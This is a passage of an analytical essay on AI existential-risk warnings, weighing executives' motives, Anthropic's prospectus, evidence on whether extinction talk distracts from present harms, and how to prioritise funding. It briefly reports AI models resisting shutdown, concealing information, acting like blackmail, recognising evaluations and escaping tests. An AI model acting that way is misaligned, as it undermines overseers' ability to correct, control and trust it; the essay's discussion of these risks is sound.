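If the companies believe their own warnings, they should ask for rules that would reduce the danger, and keep asking when it is unpopular. Altman has done this inconsistently. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that he wanted a new agency to license the most capable AI systems, with testing before release and independent audits. Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) noted that some people in the industry already feared such rules would protect the current leaders. Two years later he asked the Senate for a "light-touch regulatory framework", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders Urge Congress for ‘Light-Touch’ AI Regulations*. By September 2026 he was calling for restraint again.

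Between his first two appearances, the Trump administration replaced one that was more willing to regulate. His requests have followed political changes more closely than a steady estimate of the danger would, which is a good reason to give his word less weight. TechCentral.ie also reports that shortly before Coxon resigned, he, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended an international meeting at which the US government urged other countries to take a "hands off" approach to AI.

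Anthropic's position has been steadier. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and Amodei had published a long policy essay in June, three months before Coxon's post. But we would expect this consistency whether the position came from a lasting belief or a lasting interest.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day it had 1,224. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

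Signing the letter carried little risk. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so staff who signed were hardly defying those labs. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That is odd if they saw the letter as good publicity. They may have feared their employers, or they may simply have wanted to avoid journalists.

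The signatories also said that no company can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that nobody raced. A company in that position would sincerely want rules that bind everyone. Because a company trying to burden its competitors would ask for such rules too, judging a company's motives requires looking at what the rules contain.

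Amodei set out his most detailed proposals on 30 November. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and he thinks the government should be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model. He thinks only a law can make every company comply. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

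Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Whether he is right depends on which proposal we look at:

| Proposal | Who would probably bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments and audits | Small developers, relative to their income, unless the law exempts them |
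| A 60- to 90-day wait | The leading companies, whose rivals could use the time to catch up |
| Power to block training | Whoever is building the most powerful model |
| Tighter limits on chip exports | Nvidia and Chinese developers |

The audits fit his charge well, but the waiting period does not, because it would use up much of Anthropic's main advantage, a lead of a few months. Tighter controls on chip exports, which Amodei supports, would help his company by holding back Chinese competitors, although people who fear a race with China also support them for other reasons. Judging by the package as a whole, Anthropic seems to want rules and would like them to suit it.

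Sacks has a better point about the auditors. He says METR, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, is "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. An audit is worth much less if the auditor's friends and funders depend on the result. But this is a reason to choose different auditors or have a government body do the work, not to forgo audits. Noah (2026) takes roughly that position in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, arguing that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

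If the companies hoped that warnings would win them favorable laws, Congress had passed none by December. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Washington was losing patience with the industry's leaders and that they were becoming a political liability.

### What Anthropic told its investors

In late September, journalists obtained a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. In the draft, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own models might resist shutdown, conceal information or behave in ways resembling blackmail. About 80 of the 261 pages covered risks and 48 described the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

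The columnist at the Los Angeles Times suggested three reasons. Anthropic might have been prudent, since Amodei had talked about the danger for years and leaving it out would have looked strange. It might have been "doom-bragging", using the danger to make its product look spectacular. Or it might have wanted to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025.

Prudence is the most likely explanation, because American companies must tell investors about the main risks, and shareholders who lose money can sue if the prospectus left out something important. Lawyers therefore list almost everything. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list includes its dependence on a few large customers and the possibility that no insurer could cover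 the damage from an AI catastrophe.

If Anthropic had said nothing about extinction and a disaster had followed, a shareholder's lawyer could have quoted Amodei's own essays against it in court. So the company would have included the warning whether the risk was large or small. In Maya's terms, *f* is close to 90 percent, and the warning should barely change her mind. The theory that the warning was a distraction is harder to believe, because Anthropic reported the losses in the same document and newspapers printed both.

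The length of the risk section is more informative. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave about 38 of its 277 pages to risks when it listed in June, so lawyers do not automatically require 80 pages. The public version of Anthropic's filing, which appeared on 26 October, gave 93 of its 335 pages to risks. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems with misaligned models as ordinary engineering. He thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible.

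He is worried about AI himself, so he may be quick to notice when others play it down. Still, this is some evidence against the claim that talk of extinction attracts investors. If it did, the document that Anthropic wrote for investors should have contained a lot of it. A defender of the claim could answer that lawyers make such documents dull, and that the public essays had already attracted the investors.

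The prospectus is better evidence about specific facts, because a false statement in it could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic acknowledged in it that models may notice when they are being evaluated, which limits how well the company can judge their safety. This supports what Coxon said about models recognising tests. According to thezvi, the company also presented recursive self-improvement as central to its business and said it would lose to rivals without it. Hubinger said this process is what he fears. Marks had already given an explanation, unflattering to his employer, of how a company can pursue such a process while warning about it.

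### The interests of people who say there is no danger

People who dismiss the warnings have interests too, so suspicion should apply to both sides. Reuters, quoted by TechCentral.ie, reported that the biggest AI companies want less regulation worldwide, or to shape the rules as governments write them, because safety requirements could delay new models and hurt profits. A company with that aim gains when the public thinks AI is harmless. Nvidia earns more if it can sell chips everywhere, and Sacks and Andreessen are both venture capitalists.

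Government officials have interests too. AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth, which gives a president a reason to call the danger a hoax. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 trying to buy AI without its makers' restrictions, so its officials have little reason to welcome a warning that the technology may escape control.

Critics of the industry usually have less money at stake, but they have interests too. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna sell a book called *The AI Con*. The Los Angeles Times columnist has complained that Meta trained a model on his books without paying him. Neither fact shows that these critics are wrong.

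The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose an official would dismiss the danger 90 percent of the time if it were small, and 60 percent of the time even if it were serious. Hearing the dismissal should lower Maya's belief from 5 percent to about 3. If she lets the chief executive's warning move her only slightly because he has something to gain, she should treat the official's reassurance the same way.

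### What a motive cannot settle

A plumber tells a homeowner that her boiler is leaking carbon monoxide and offers to replace it for £3,000. Because he would profit from the sale, she has good reason to get a second opinion or buy a detector, but it would be foolish to conclude that the boiler is safe. Philosophers call that mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

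Asking about the plumber's motives is not a fallacy in itself. His honesty matters a great deal if his word is the only evidence, less once he shows her the detector, and hardly at all once a neighbour's detector gives the same reading.

Statements about AI differ in the same way. Hubinger's 10 percent is close to the plumber's bare word, because nobody else can repeat the reasoning that produced it. A listener has to consider Hubinger's knowledge, interests and colleagues, and may reasonably discount the number heavily. Marks's statement that AI systems broke out of tests and into real companies can be checked against outside evidence. Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the company that suffered it was not selling OpenAI's models. The British government's AI Security Institute ran the Zero Energy hacking test itself. Someone who distrusts every AI executive can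 still use those results.

Sacks distinguishes the motives behind a warning from its truth more carefully than some of the people who quote him. In May 2025 he accused Anthropic of having an agenda, but in the same conversation he said that superintelligence growing beyond human control was a legitimate worry, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He objected that people were hyping the concern "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He has since said he fears that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions.

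## Whether attention to future risks takes attention from present harms

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk about extinction makes people give less attention to wrongful arrests, fraud or pollution than they otherwise would. Evidence that people talk more about extinction is not enough to support this. A rise in attention to present harms would not refute it either, because interest in almost everything about AI has grown since ChatGPT appeared, and attention to those harms could have risen more without the talk about extinction.

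The answer also depends on which resource is supposed to be limited. People can start to fear one thing without fearing another any less, but a front page has room for only a few stories. A foundation has a limited budget, though a new cause can bring in new donors. A legislature has limited time, though one law can address several problems. The hypothesis might therefore be false for public worry but true for press coverage, research funding or legislation.

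### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence is about public worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a convenient pattern.

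In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They then realised that this question might mix up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

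The existential headlines did raise participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. Participants still worried more about immediate harms, because they thought AI was more capable of causing them and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. This would be odd if they had human extinction in mind, so some may have been picturing something milder.

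The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms. They had these effects, compared with the control group:

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
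| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies and adjusted the p-values upwards, because even if none of the hypotheses were true, about three would have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

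Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from the one the distraction hypothesis predicts, although only one is clearly more than chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Its adjusted p-value is 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold, which does not prove that there was no effect. A fall is also plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of the world.

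Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce the fall. Based on its published p-value, the true effect probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a fall as big as the one in Study 2 but not a small one. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement.

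A more serious limitation is that participants did not have to choose between the two kinds of harm. A participant can rate both nine out of ten, but a minister has to divide limited time between them. Asking participants to divide £10 between a charity that helps victims of AI fraud and one that studies loss of control would test this trade-off more directly. The experiments also measured opinions after a single exposure to five headlines, two years before the wave of coverage in 2026. Months of front-page coverage might affect people differently.

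### Worry during the 2026 warnings

That wave provides a rough test outside the laboratory. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed since March. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

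Other polls had similar results. A Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September found that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the same survey, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. With 1,277 respondents, the three-point rise could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a fall. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that concern about job losses was widespread that week, as in earlier polls.

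These polls have no control group, so they can't rule out that talk of extinction reduced worry about present harms while the Hugging Face attack and arguments over data centres increased it, leaving the total unchanged. It would help to know who changed their minds. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of American liberals had this worry in 2023 and 61 percent have it now, while the figure for conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If fear of extinction displaces other fears, worry about harms such as discrimination and surveillance should have fallen among liberals relative to conservatives over the same three years. A pollster could check this by asking the same people about extinction and about those harms.

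Attention to AI's future risks might also take attention from problems other than AI's present harms. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported a Chapman University survey in which people were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. Gebru, who told Musk that climate change was the existential risk, might find that more troubling. But the ranking does not show that AI made anyone less afraid of climate change.

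### What the press covers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined which AI harms English-language news outlets in 27 countries reported between January 2022 and October 2024. It used the AI model GPT-4o to summarise and sort the harms in 16,312 articles. Of these articles, 50.6 percent mentioned societal risks, chiefly economic damage and political deception, and 32.9 percent mentioned risks to legal rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent.

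Even in the period that included the pause letter and the extinction statement, articles on societal risks outnumbered those on existential risk by about seven to one. The count is approximate, because the model put about 15 percent of a test sample into plainly wrong categories and the researchers could not collect paywalled articles. But errors of that size are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

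The environment is a better example for the critics. Only 1.9 percent of the articles mentioned environmental damage, about a quarter as many as mentioned existential risk. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about existential risk than left-leaning ones (9.1 against 6.8 percent) and less about the environment (0.7 against 2.4 percent). Existential risk may have crowded out the environment, but right-leaning outlets may simply write less about pollution of any kind.

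Broad categories can also hide a change of subject. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) groups AI's failures and limitations with its dangerous capabilities. In that category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about the annihilation of humankind. Replacing a story of the first kind with one of the second would not change the category's total.

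Newer figures are harder to interpret. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks news reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts them into 14 themes, some of which have gained a share of the coverage while others have lost it. On its monitor's website, the OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have become a smaller part of all AI news. Suppose a newspaper used to print 100 articles about AI a month, 40 of them about incidents, and now prints 200, 60 of them about incidents. The share has fallen from 40 to 30 percent, although the number of articles about incidents has risen by half. The other 80 extra articles might be about extinction, but they might equally be about share prices and new products.

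None of these counts gives a separate figure for September 2026. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, complains that reporters spent weeks telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He thinks the rushed adoption of unfinished AI could kill many people, but that the coverage was not about this. To test his complaint, someone could count articles on a few present harms, such as wrongful arrests and pollution from data centres, before, during and after September. If the number fell and then recovered when the warnings left the front page, that would be good evidence that the warnings had drawn attention from present harms.

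### Where the money goes

In 2023, Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about existential risk, examined five indicators: policy, internet searches, social media followers, the history of environmental campaigns and research money. Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence from this analysis. Extinction became a major news story in spring 2023, so if donors were losing interest in present harms, they should have started to give less to work on them.

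The largest grants to groups working on AI's present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Gebru's institute received $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

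Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after that spring. Weeks with more searches about existential risk had slightly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly fewer for copyright, adjusting for general interest in AI. For most topics the relationship was too weak to distinguish from zero. Bender and Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before, perhaps because journalists reporting on extinction risk wanted to quote someone who disagreed.

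These indicators rule out a sudden collapse of interest in present harms, but not a slower or smaller loss. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of the 2023 funding before the warnings. ChatGPT also made every kind of AI work more attractive to donors, and we don't know how much they would have given if nobody had talked about extinction.

Later funding does not seem to show a retreat from work on present harms either. In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed $500 million over five years to making AI serve people and communities. Work on existential risk has also received large sums. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and dates it to 2024. But most of that money came from a cryptocurrency donation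 in 2021, before the warnings became front-page news. It is hard to know what the donor would otherwise have supported, but there is little reason to think it would have been research on biased hiring software.

### The argument in premises

Critics of the warnings usually describe a chain of causes rather than a simple competition for money. In "Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk", Swoboda and colleagues collect their arguments from newspapers and blogs and write them out formally:

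1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - Technology executives dominate debates about policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders concentrate their proposed laws on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
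3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues think neither has much support. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That gives him a professional interest in this judgment, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, according to an annual index that Swoboda and colleagues cite. They find no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase, and suggest that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. Even if the warnings attracted money, companies could spend some of it on fixing present problems.

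Executives were prominent in policy debates before anyone asked them about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives also had a lot of influence. The claim about self-regulation has become less accurate since they wrote, because some executives, including Amodei, now ask for binding law. A critic can still object that the executives are choosing what gets debated.

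The evidence for the claim about public discussion has become stronger. Swoboda and colleagues thought it was limited, and gave examples from 2024 of companies reacting to present embarrassments. Google's chief executive, for instance, called biased pictures from its Gemini model unacceptable, and the company took the image feature offline. But Lennard noted that in September 2026 the heads of three leading AI developers all talked publicly about existential risk within about a week. That makes it much harder to deny that companies sometimes direct attention to the future, although it does not show that the public stopped thinking about the present.

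On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, since a person who starts to worry about AI for one reason may notice others. They concede that some trade-offs may exist. For example, a developer might spend its safety budget on removing biased and abusive text from training data, which might not help prevent a loss of control over AI.

Their version of the argument is also harder to defend than it needs to be. Its first premise claims all four effects, so disproving any one of them refutes the premise, but a critic needs to show only one to make the objection. If legislators dropped a bill on tenant screening to work on superintelligence, that would be a distraction regardless of what investors or executives did.

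### Laws on present harms and on advanced AI

California's choices in 2024 did not fit the hypothesis that attention to future risks takes attention from present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on fake images and similar present problems, but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

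The following year, American legislators passed both kinds of law:

| Law | Main concern | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | May 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models | September 2025 |
| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbots, especially for children and suicidal users | October 2025 |
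| RAISE Act (New York) | Severe harm from the most advanced models | December 2025 |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks from AI, and SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, two weeks apart, and both took effect on 1 January 2026. If SB 53 had taken the legislature's attention away from present harms, SB 243 should have failed or been delayed. Congress passed the federal law on nonconsensual intimate images, a present harm, almost unanimously, and it has passed no comparable law on the risk of extinction from AI.

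Laws against present harms from AI have suffered setbacks, but it isn't clear that attention to future risks caused them. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in 2024, then postponed it in August 2025 after businesses complained about the cost and difficulty of complying. Their complaint was about regulation in general, and they might well have said the same about a law on advanced models.

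The clearest case of shared interests came in the summer of 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. The ban would have threatened rules on fake images and discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. Child-safety campaigners, musicians, state officials of both parties and people worried about extinction all opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Some organisations regularly work on both kinds of problem. The youth group Encode began in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions, and later co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53.

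Arvind Narayanan changed his mind partly because of such cases. In 2023 he, Lazar and colleagues had argued that present harms should come first. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had been wrong about future risks distracting from present harms, and that he had thought so for more than a year. He thought the evidence had not supported this worry, either for individual opinions or for the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's 2023 order, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

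Some people worried about extinction say that the Trump administration refuses to listen to them because it associates the word "safety" with campaigns against bias. If they are right, attention to present harms has sometimes reduced attention to existential risk.

By 2026, neither concern about future risks nor concern about present harms had led to much federal action in the United States. The Straits Times reported in September that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, had both called for federal action on AI and that little had come of it. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state committees, likewise describes national policy as largely stalled. Competition between the two concerns is a poor explanation for why neither has made much progress. Opposition to regulation and a president who wants AI to develop quickly are a better one.

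### The people who set the agenda

Critics reply that none of the surveys measures the attention that matters most, that of the few ministers, officials and funders who decide which problems get a summit, a research institute or a team of inspectors. The public may never notice what they leave out. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about AI risk influence which problems governments prioritize. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites a similar argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

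This objection is fair, and the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 offers some evidence for it. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers had said that they did not mean to minimise present harms, but thought other international bodies and national governments could handle them better. That makes sense for a meeting between countries, provided that others are addressing those harms.

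In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the displacement critics describe, because officials explicitly excluded a present harm, bias, to concentrate on the risks they considered most serious. But some of those risks were also present harms. In the same announcement, the government created a team to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and the production of child abuse images.

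*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined AI policy across Africa and found that the discussion of safety was shallow and "focused overwhelmingly on near-term concerns". Economic development dominated every country's policy. An African campaigner against biased software would therefore have more reason to blame enthusiasm for growth than fear of extinction for taking the government's attention.

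Experts do not seem to have settled on extinction as their main concern either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems tied for fourth. The five-year limit probably favoured nearer problems, and the experts were not the officials who write budgets. A better test of the critics' claim would use those officials' records to compare how many inspectors a government assigned to hiring software, police face recognition and advanced models before and after it set up an institute for advanced AI, and to check whether the new staff came from the older teams.

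## How to weigh certain present harms against uncertain future ones

Even if talk of extinction takes no attention away from present harms, someone still has to decide where the next researcher, inspector or million pounds should go. Work on present harms reduces damage that is certainly happening, while work on existential risk slightly reduces the chance of a disaster that may never happen.

A common way to compare the two is by expected harm, which is the number of people harmed multiplied by the probability of the harm. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a faulty AI system harms 10,000 people a year and will stay in use for ten years, so that it harms 100,000 people in all. Suppose also that advanced AI has a probability *p* of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected harms are equal when

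*p* × 8 billion = 100,000

This makes *p* 0.00125 percent, or one chance in 80,000. Most published estimates of the risk are far higher, so if size were all that mattered, almost anyone who takes the catastrophe seriously would have to put it first.

### What the next million pounds achieves

But a million pounds won't remove either harm completely. Suppose it would remove 10 percent of the present harm, by paying engineers to fix the system's worst faults. That spares 10,000 people. Suppose the same money, spent on research into misalignment, would remove only 0.01 percent of the risk of catastrophe, so that a 10 percent chance became a 9.999 percent chance. The expected number of lives saved is then

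*p* × 8 billion × 0.0001 = *p* × 800,000

This equals 10,000 when *p* is 1.25 percent. The break-even probability is now a thousand times higher, although neither harm has changed in size. It depends on how much of the risk the money can remove, which people who set priorities call tractability:

| Share of the catastrophic risk that £1 million removes | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0125% |
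| 0.1% | 0.125% |
| 0.01% | 1.25% |
| 0.001% | 12.5% |
| 0.0001% | none (it would have to be 125%) |

In the bottom row, the money does more good on the present harm even if the catastrophe is otherwise certain, because spending it on the research would hardly make the catastrophe less likely. In the top row, a person who thinks extinction is very unlikely should still fund the research. So two people can agree about how likely extinction is and disagree about what to fund, or agree about what to fund and disagree about how likely extinction is.

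The share is at least as hard to estimate as *p*, and it could be negative. For example, OpenAI's founders wanted to create a responsible competitor to DeepMind, but they may have sped up the race. Work on present harms has an advantage because its effects are easier to measure. A police force can count wrongful arrests before and after it changes a rule.

The calculation also contains moral judgments. It counts a wrongful arrest as equal to a death. If a death is 50 times as bad, the break-even probability falls from 1.25 percent to 0.025 percent. If instead the victims of the present harm deserve ten times the usual weight because institutions have neglected them, it rises to 12.5 percent.

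Comparing expected harms also gives no extra weight to certainty. At the break-even point, the choice is between definitely sparing 10,000 people and having one chance in 800,000 of saving everyone. Many people would spare the 10,000 and would not accept that this was a mistake. Yet many of the same people buy fire insurance, accepting a small certain loss to protect against a large unlikely one. The comparison is imperfect because insurance pays out whenever there is a fire, while the research would almost certainly make no difference.

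### What surveys of AI researchers measure

The most quoted figure for *p* comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the organisation AI Impacts. The survey asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities.

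Critics object both to AI Impacts and to its asking researchers for probabilities. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected a bias towards alarm, and that AI Impacts has received money from groups that promote effective altruism, a movement known for worrying about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

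O'Donovan and colleagues, whose results Nature featured in April 2026, instead asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4 percent of those invited.

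Only 3.4 percent of the answers to that question named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). No worry dominated, and the ranking depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. They counted "alignment and control" (4 percent), "advanced AI" (2 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) separately from existential risk. Together, the four categories could account for up to about 10 percent of the answers, close to the figure for malicious use.

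A researcher can put a 5 percent chance on extinction and still worry most about fraud, so the surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction, which is the number the calculation needs. The question from O'Donovan and colleagues shows how researchers rank their worries, and the results are evidence against the claim that most of the field is deeply worried about extinction.

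For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, about 10 percent of those invited. (P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. It is reasonable to hold both views, as at least a fifth of the respondents must have done.

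Field found that opinions tended to fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can always switch off and another that sees it as an agent that may resist. The least worried people were the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Field suggests that explaining these ideas better would help, but people who are already worried are more likely to read about them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

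The choice of sample can change the result a lot. Before a public event at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. Surveys of researchers may have a milder form of the same problem, in either direction, because their response rates are 10 percent or less.

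In the newer MIT survey, from late 2025, a panel of 272 specialists thought that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A bad enough wave of fraud would qualify, so these figures can't be used as *p*. The survey is more useful on tractability, because the experts also considered cost-effective countermeasures. They expected these to lower every risk, although five would stay above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

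### Forecasts without a track record

Professional forecasters disagree even more than researchers do. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares a group of nine "expert forecasters" with a larger study of superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) and other experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the average from Metaculus, a website where users make forecasts. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) discusses forecasters that are AI systems, part of a project that involves Philip Tetlock, a leading researcher on prediction.

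| Who made the estimate | What AI would do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nine "expert forecasters", 2023 | Kill most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Cause extinction, or nearly, by 2100 | about 3% |
| Superforecasters and other experts | Cause extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | Kill about a billion people by 2050 | below 5% |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | Kill about a billion people by 2030 | below 0.5% |

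The numbers are only roughly comparable because the events and deadlines differ, but they fall on both sides of 1.25 percent. With the invented budget above, a Metaculus user would fund the misalignment research, and a superforecaster would fund fixing the faulty system.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closest, but says predictions vary widely "because we are clueless". That is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a precise figure, but not to assume the risk is small, because a person with no idea what *p* is can't be confident that it is below 1.25 percent. Higher estimates also count for more in calculations like this. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.38 percent and 5 percent should use the average, about 2.7 percent, which is above the break-even point.

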